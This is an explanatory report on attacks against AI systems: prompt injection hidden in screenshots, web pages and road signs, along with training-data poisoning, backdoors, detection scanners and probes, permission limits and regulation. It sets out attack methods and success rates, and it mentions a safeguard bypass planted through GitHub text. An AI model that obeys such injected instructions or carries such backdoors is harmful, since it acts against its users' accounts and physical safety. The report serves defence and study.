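AI browsers give an attacker a simpler opportunity, because the model can read text in an image that the user overlooks. Perplexity's browser, Comet, lets people take a screenshot of a web page and ask its assistant about it. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib put an instruction on a page in a colour so close to the background that a person would hardly notice it. When a user took a screenshot, Comet extracted the text and passed it to the model without separating it from the user's question, and the model followed the instruction using the browser's tools. Chaikin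 and Sahib couldn't tell how Comet extracted the text, because its code isn't public.

A preview would do nothing here, since the user would be looking at the same faint lettering.

Another AI browser, Fellou, resisted hidden text to some extent but treated visible page text as trustworthy. Telling the assistant to go to a website, without asking about the page, was enough to send the site's text to the model, where it could override what the user wanted.

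Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and plans AI features of its own, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. Their reports are still specific enough for the companies to check. They told Fellou in August 2025 and Perplexity on 1 October, and published both findings on 21 October. They don't report success rates or whether either company fixed the problem.

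The damage could be serious because the assistant acts with the user's logins, so an instruction on one site can make it act in the user's bank or email account on another. Brave recommends keeping AI browsing separate from ordinary browsing, and letting the assistant open sites or read email only when the user explicitly asks. The separation seems more useful, because in the Fellou attack the user had explicitly asked the browser to open the page.

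### Signs that robots and cars read

An attacker can give a robot hostile instructions by putting up a sign where its camera will see it. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) studies this attack on drones and cars in which a multimodal model processes camera images and writes a command, such as stop or proceed, that other software carries out. The attacker has no access to the vehicle or its software, but knows the system prompt and can test signs on the same model beforehand. Knowing the prompt is a generous assumption if the company keeps it secret.

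Signs that simply stated a command often failed. While pedestrians were crossing, a driving system built on GPT-4o ignored one sign telling it to go but obeyed another with the same word in different colours. The team therefore ran an automated search over both wording and appearance for signs that worked across many pictures of a scene.

The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's chosen answer. The first three rows use pictures that were not used in the search, with the sign added digitally. The last two use printed signs and a small robot car with another vehicle blocking its way.

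| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5 8B, no sign | InternVL2.5 8B, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone chooses a roof to land on | 0.0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone looks for a particular car | 0.0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Car decides what to do in traffic | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign to one side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

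InternVL, the smaller open model, looks safer in the columns with a sign, but it gave the attacker's answer quite often without one. In the traffic tests, it was already wrong a third of the time before the sign was added, and the sign raised that by only about 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was easier to steer because it reads text better. The robot-car rates come from photographs taken with the car's camera, so they seem to count commands to go ahead, not collisions.

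A simulated drone flew the whole manoeuvre. It could land on either of two roofs, one clear and one covered in debris. It always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but with a sign on the debris-covered roof, it landed there in 92% of runs.

GPT-4o's explanations suggest that it recognized the danger. In one robot-car test, it described the obstacle and noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but went ahead because the sign suggested this was safe. Better object recognition wouldn't have corrected that decision.

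A sign's wording mattered more than its appearance. In the landing task on GPT-4o, signs with poor wording and carefully chosen colours worked 6.3% of the time, signs with good wording and plain colours 25.5%, and signs with good wording and chosen colours 72.8%. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English also worked in the team's examples, so bystanders might not understand a sign that the vehicle follows.

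Designing a sign for one exact camera view raised its success rate on that view to 84.4%, but the sign worked on only 48.4% of new pictures. A sign designed for many views worked almost as well on new pictures as on those used to design it. An attacker who can't predict the drone's exact approach would therefore do better with a sign designed for many views.

One defence Burbano and colleagues suggest is training models not to recognise text in their input. A car couldn't fully use this defence because it has to obey stop signs and temporary notices at roadworks. It needs to distinguish signs that have authority from those that don't, much as a person would distrust a handwritten "go" taped to a stationary van. Both models in these tests date from 2024, and newer ones may do this better, but finding out would require repeating the tests.

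### What deployed agents do now

Companies that sell agents have begun to publish how often injected instructions succeed. The success rate depends heavily on the kind of agent and the number of attempts, as figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show in a system card that VentureBeat reported on in February 2026. A graphical-interface agent clicks and types in ordinary programs and usually sees the screen as a series of screenshots.

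| Claude Opus 4.6 as | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent in a restricted environment | 200 | off | 0% |
| Graphical-interface agent | 1 | off | 17.8% |
| Graphical-interface agent | 200 | off | 78.6% |
| Graphical-interface agent | 200 | on | 57.1% |

If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, about 79% of attacks would have succeeded within eight attempts and virtually all within 200. The actual rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so some attacks must have been far harder than others, and roughly a fifth never worked. The safeguards helped, but most attacks still succeeded when the attacker could keep trying.

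Newer models do much better. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5's largest gains in agent safety over Opus 4.8 were in resisting prompt injection, across coding, computer use and browsing. According to The Decoder, attacks on browser agents running Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan that wasn't specific to screenshots, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

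The zero success rate is impressive, but it isn't directly comparable with the 57.1% for Opus 4.6, which came from a different kind of agent and test. Even if the 129 scenarios were a fair random sample of real attacks, a true success rate as high as 2.3% would produce no successes about one time in twenty. Real attackers also don't choose their attacks at random. Anthropic tested its Chrome extension with an automated attacker that tries and combines techniques already known to work. That test is demanding, but it can't measure resistance to techniques nobody has thought of yet. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

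The closest outside evidence for GPT and Gemini models is the test by Chen, Tsai and colleagues on images of documents. Its results are less reassuring, because instructions adapted to each model's replies worked far more often than plainly worded ones. Buyers comparing two products should therefore ask whether the testers could adapt their instructions, how many attempts they had and which safeguards were on, because any of these could matter more than the choice of model.

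### Demonstrations and real victims

The attacks on Gemini CLI, Comet, Fellou and the robot car were all demonstrations in which researchers set up both the attack and the victim. Neither Trail of Bits nor Chaikin and Sahib describe anyone losing data to a criminal this way.

A shortage of reported victims is only weak evidence that nobody has tried these attacks, because a real case could be hard to recognise. The records of the calendar theft would show the user's assistant sending an email through an account the user had connected, and the picture on the user's disk would still look harmless. In Burbano and colleagues' scenario, the attacker takes the sign down afterwards.

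## Why ordinary security controls miss these attacks, and what catches them

Ordinary security software looks for malicious code and break-ins. The calendar theft involved neither, and training data poisoning usually involves neither, since a poisoned page can be an ordinary file that the developer chose to collect.

The table compares the nine cases and gives the best result each attack achieved. The researchers counted success in different ways, so the figures can't be used to rank the attacks.

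| Case | What the attacker must reach | Dose | What changes | Best measured success | What weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Web pages used in pretraining | 250 documents | Model | Worked at all four sizes, up to 13 billion parameters | Clean training, tested on a similar backdoor |
| Opinions in web comments | Comment sections | 0.1% of tokens | Model | Preference up 20.7 points | Clean instruction tuning, which left 0.9 to 7.4 points |
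| Command run by an agent | Web pages used in pretraining | About 500,000 short documents | Model | 92.7% within 32 attempts, 50.9% in one | Smaller doses |
| Poisoned instruction tuning | Instruction examples | Often 1% to 2% of examples | Model | 99.3% | Dropping high-loss examples or stopping early, at a cost in accuracy |
| Two poisoned stages | Instruction and preference data | About 450 examples with DPO | Model | 100% | Clean preference data |
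| Harmless-looking data | Most of a fine-tuning dataset | Thousands of examples | Model | 96% | Paraphrasing, clean examples |
| Readable text in an image | A picture the model receives | One picture | Input only | 100% with no typed request | A typed request that conflicts with the picture |
| Small pixel changes | A picture the model receives | One picture | Input only | 99% on a model the attacker holds | Compression, resizing, voting over masked copies |
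| Hidden instructions in products | A picture, page or sign the product processes | One item | Input only | 92.5%, for a sign and a robot car | Product safeguards, in part |

### Cleaning the input

Input sanitising removes dangerous content before a program processes it, and works when that content has a recognisable form. For language models, the nearest equivalent is a list of banned phrases. David C warns against relying on one because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

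Images widen the gap. Jica, Verberne and colleagues point out in *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) that the usual defences against prompt injection inspect the typed text but ignore the pixels of any accompanying picture. A product could extract the writing from each picture and run the text filter on it. This might catch the writing on a card on a fridge door, provided the software examines the version of the picture that the model will get. It would not catch pixel changes that contain no letters.

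The cleaning steps that worked mostly damaged the payload without detecting it. Paraphrasing web pages removed nearly all the random characters that teach a model to write gibberish, and JPEG compression disrupted most of CrossMPI's altered pictures. But processing can also create the problem. When products shrank Trail of Bits' pictures, the hidden instruction became readable.

Sanitising is even less likely to catch a backdoor, because the trigger can be a file path that a user mentions for innocent reasons.

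### Scanning for known or unusual content

A signature scanner compares files with known malicious code. A downloaded model consists of weights (the parameters) and the code that runs them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can hide malware in model files so that it runs as soon as someone loads the model, and that ordinary malware scanning is the right defence against this. A backdoor in the weights changes only the numbers, so the scanner has no malicious code to match.

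Anomaly scanners look for unusual items instead. Their value depends on the share of the poison they catch. If a scanner removes a fraction $c$ of the poisoned documents, an attacker who needs $n$ of them in the corpus has to place

$$\frac{n}{1-c}$$

If an attack needs 250 poisoned samples to get past a scanner, the attacker must submit 2,500 when the scanner catches 90% of them. If the scanner catches only 6%, the most that any word filter or reviewer managed against Phantom Transfer, the attacker must submit 266.

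Developers of pretraining corpora can tolerate many false alarms. Suppose a corpus has 10 billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a scanner catches 90% of the poisoned documents but wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones. It discards about 10 million clean documents, a loss the developer would barely notice, and leaves 25 poisoned ones, well below the 100 that were too few to work in the gibberish experiment. People can't find the poisoned documents by hand. Only one in about 44,000 flagged documents would be poisoned, and someone who read 10,000 documents at random from the whole corpus would have a 0.025% chance of seeing any.

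Instruction-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, so a person could read a whole one. But they might not notice the poison, because poisoned examples can have correct labels or read like good, concise answers.

### Access control and file checks

Access control is meant to keep out intruders, but in six of the nine cases the attackers don't need to break in. They use web pages, comments or pictures that the system accepts from strangers by design.

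It does help with post-training data, where the poison has to come from an employee, a contractor or a supplier. Bowers, Ali and colleagues found in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) that someone who can edit a safeguard classifier's training data can poison it too.

File integrity checks compare a file's hash with a trusted value. They catch an attacker who buys a lapsed domain and replaces the images it hosted, or who tampers with a model between its publisher and the customer. But a page that was already poisoned when the crawler first saved it has a valid hash, and so does a backdoored model whose developer released it without knowing about the backdoor.

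### Testing before release

Testers can find only the behaviour that their tests set off. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents looked like clean ones without the trigger. Attacks without a trigger should be easier to find, and Banerjee and Aarne (*AI Integrity*, 2026) consider political bias relatively straightforward to detect in standard evaluations. That seems right only if someone thinks to test the affected subject, since the models poisoned with medical misinformation did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks.

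A company that adapts someone else's model should also test its own finished version, because tuning on clean data can bring out a backdoor, as it did in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

Backdoors are often less precise than their makers intend, which gives testers some help. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, gave backdoored models random subsets of the trigger's tokens. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 often responded to three tokens out of five, while Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, was harder to activate with partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that substitute trigger words can also produce harmful answers. Testers still have to get close to the trigger, and Bullwinkel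 and colleagues note that an attacker could train the model to ignore near misses.

Testing is more informative about prompt injection, because the testers can send the same kinds of pictures and pages as an attacker.

### Why studies disagree about repair

A developer who suspects that training data was poisoned can train the model further on clean data. Published results on whether this works look contradictory, and the table gives four of them.

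| Planted behaviour | Stage of entry | Dose | Measure | Effect of clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing to harmful requests after a trigger | Instruction tuning | 90 examples | Any agreement to help | From over 90% to about 0% |
| Running a command after a common kind of file path (4 billion parameters) | Pretraining | 0.1% of tokens | Command in any of 32 attempts | From 30.2% to 92.7% |
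| Favouring a company, with no trigger (1.3 billion parameters) | Pretraining | 0.1% of tokens | Which of two sentences is likelier | From 19.0 points to 2.6 |
| Uploading a file of secrets | Finished model supplied by the attacker | Attacker controls the training | Success rate | From 100% to between 7% and 20% |

The stage at which poison enters a model doesn't by itself explain whether it lasts. The command and the company preference both entered during pretraining, but clean training strengthened the first and nearly erased the second. In Zhang and colleagues' 2024 experiments, three kinds of pretraining poison also lasted, while the kind meant to make models answer harmful requests did not.

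The amount of poisoned data explains little of the difference between the command and the preference. Each made up 0.1% of the training tokens, or roughly 100 million poisoned tokens for the command and 50 million for the preference at the sizes shown.

The content of the clean data seems more important. In Sanderson and colleagues' study, it directly opposed the planted behaviour, and in the file-upload study, it closely resembled the poison. But nothing in Hu and colleagues' clean data contradicted the planted rule.

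This leaves the effect of model size unexplained. The command backdoor grew stronger as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the company preference faded as they grew from 65 million to 1.3 billion, so the two ranges barely overlap. Instruction tuning may change larger models more, which could both overwrite a slight leaning towards a company and give an agent the skills it needs to act on a planted rule. Nobody has tested this by planting both behaviours in the same models.

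The disagreement looks larger than it is because the two results measure different things. One is a 2.6-point shift in which of two sentences a model assigns the higher probability, and the other is the share of prompts (92.7%) on which a model produced a command within 32 attempts.

Ordinary clean training is therefore an unreliable repair, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't check whether it worked. Some methods can even hide the problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that adversarial training made the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* harder to detect. Targeted latent adversarial training, in which developers disturb a model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour and then train against it, has been more promising. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger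 in the models tested.

### Records of where data came from

Data provenance is a record of where each item came from and how it was later changed. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping auditable records as well as filtering out poisoned content. The records don't prove that data is clean, but they let a developer find and remove everything a bad supplier contributed, then retrain the model. This helps most with datasets from vendors, where Phantom Transfer would be hard to spot by reading the data.

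Records are less useful for web text, because an address identifies the site that hosted a comment but usually not the person who wrote it. Banerjee and Aarne also describe what they call an attack already carried out in the wild. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public GitHub repositories, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was trained on it, which let users get past the model's safety rules. Their source is an article that Pliny co-wrote. If the account is right, accurate records would have listed GitHub, a source that developers use deliberately.

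### Reconstructing a trigger from the finished model

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that looks for a backdoor without knowing the trigger or the payload. It takes advantage of memorisation. Their backdoored models could reproduce parts of their fine-tuning data, and they reproduced the poisoned examples more exactly than the clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

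1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets the model continue. The model often writes out a memorised training example, trigger included. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings, which vary the randomness and the way the model picks its words.
2. It searches the outputs for strings that keep recurring, with a technique biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
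3. It cuts those strings into short pieces, scores each piece as a possible trigger and keeps the best ten.
4. It puts each of the ten in front of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's answers change sharply.

The score in the third step is an average over a set of ordinary prompts $P$:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\Big[\gamma\,L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta\,L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta\,L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Big]$$

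Here $x$ is the candidate, $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed weights, and a low total suggests that the candidate is a trigger. $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much the rest of the prompt draws on the candidate through attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly tokens influence each other. Backdoored models tend to process a trigger almost separately from the request, so this term is low for a real trigger.

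$L_{\text{ent}}$ measures the randomness, or entropy, of the model's output. A model choosing evenly among eight next tokens has an entropy of about 2.1. If a trigger makes one token 99% likely and leaves 1% for another, the entropy falls to about 0.06. $L_{\text{div}}$ measures how likely the model's usual answer still is when the candidate trigger is in the prompt. A real trigger makes that answer unlikely.

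The scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to produce a fixed sentence and 5 of 6 backdoored to produce insecure code. It wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models, but that is a small sample for a tool meant to screen public model collections. A scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would pass all 13 about one time in eighteen. On the fixed-sentence backdoors it beat two earlier detectors, but its lead over the better one, BAIT, is hard to measure because some of BAIT's published rates don't correspond to whole numbers of the models listed.

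When the scanner missed a fixed-sentence backdoor, it had usually failed to isolate the trigger among the leaked strings or ranked it outside the top ten. Microsoft says the scanner also needs the model's files, so a customer who can reach a model only through a company's interface can't use it. It adds that the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response and that nobody has yet tried it on multimodal models.

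The scanner might well miss the backdoor from the 250-document experiment. Random text has high entropy, so the entropy term would count against the real trigger. Microsoft also tested only backdoors that came from fine-tuning. Chat markers seem less likely to draw out a rule that a model learned from ordinary prose on web pages, as Hu and colleagues' agents did.

Topic triggers are another problem for Microsoft's scanner, because a topic has no single recurring string for it to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea on a backdoor that responds to enthusiasm about Harry Potter, and only 1 of 512 unprompted samples had anything to do with it. The test used short samples at one setting, so it wasn't a full run of the scanner.

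Attackers also choose how intensively to train a backdoor into a model. In tests of older detectors, *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) reports that backdoors trained more lightly or heavily than usual were much harder to detect. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their models until the results stopped improving, so their detection rate may not hold for more lightly trained backdoors.

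### Audits of a model's internal activity

An auditor with access to the parameters can also use a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity as it processes prompts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that recognised when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that they scored a random triggered prompt above a random ordinary one more than 99% of the time. The probes worked even when the examples used to train them were unrelated to the trigger.

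Probes can't find a dormant backdoor, because they need a prompt that activates it. They are better suited to monitoring a model in use, when the attacker supplies the trigger. But if only one prompt in a million contained the trigger, and a probe caught 99% of those but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others, staff would see about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. An attacker who knew about the probe might also train the backdoor to avoid it.

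*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that a trigger moves a harmful request's internal representation close to that of a harmless one, so a monitor that looks for harmful requests could miss the request.

Finding the part of a model that recognises a trigger may not be enough to turn the backdoor off. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers separated the models' internal activity into distinct features, some of which identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. Some of those features had no control over the language switch, while removing others suppressed it. The researchers knew the trigger, an advantage that an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't have.

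### Limiting what the model can do

Restricting a model's permissions helps whether the attacker poisoned its training or put an instruction in a picture. David C treats a language model as a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone without its privileges can trick into using them. He thinks developers may never fully prevent this, so they should limit the harm with rules outside the model. He suggests a language model may be the wrong tool if a business can't tolerate the remaining risk.

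He recommends a rule that came out of a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. While the insurer's assistant handles a claimant's letter and photographs, it could look up that claimant's file but couldn't approve a payment or open another customer's records. The claimant would then gain little from an instruction on a fridge door.

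The rule doesn't stop a poisoned agent, because the request can come from an honest user with full rights to the machine. Stopping Hu and colleagues' backdoor would need a separate limit, such as letting the agent download files only from approved sites. Asking the user to confirm each command is a weaker defense, since downloading and running a script looks normal when the user has asked for setup help. Confirmation should work better when the action has nothing to do with the request, such as emailing a calendar after someone asks about a picture.

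Limiting a model's permissions doesn't help when its answer causes the harm. An assistant can repeat false medical claims, or tell an insurer that a dry kitchen is flooded, without using any tools. The insurer would have to check for water damage some other way before paying.

David C also advises logging inputs, outputs and tool calls, because attackers usually need several tries and failed calls can reveal them early. Logging should help catch attackers who adapt their instructions to a model's replies, but it won't reveal one who computes an altered picture on a public model and sends it once.

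### Official guidance and law

The official texts cover more than the experiments do, and most of them are advisory. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the NIST taxonomy, classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. For generative AI, it covers the supply chain, direct and indirect prompt injection, misuse and the security of agents. The OECD notes that the taxonomy lists mitigations for each kind of attack and assesses their limits, which makes it more useful as a checklist than as a standard to pass.

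On 22 May 2025, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI and their foreign partners published *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide to protecting the data used to train and operate AI systems. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) lists the guide's three main risks as weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift, which is gradual change in the data a system receives. The agencies recommend controls for four phases of a system's life. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guide, but doesn't require them to follow it.

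David C warns in an article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre against treating prompt injection like SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. SQL injection has become rare on websites since peaking around 2010. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their software, this time without a complete remedy.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to exploit their weaknesses. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the technical measures must include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples. The article doesn't mention prompt injection by name, but its wording on outsiders who alter a system's outputs seems broad enough to cover it.

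Article 15 doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved its start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says Annex III covers areas such as recruitment, credit checks, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. An assistant that handles home insurance claims would therefore probably fall outside Annex III. Most systems on the market before those dates will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly.

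The EU AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. Developers must publish a summary of their training content. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that Article 55 covers robustness and cybersecurity. The insurer's supplier may therefore have legal duties about poisoned data well before the insurer does.
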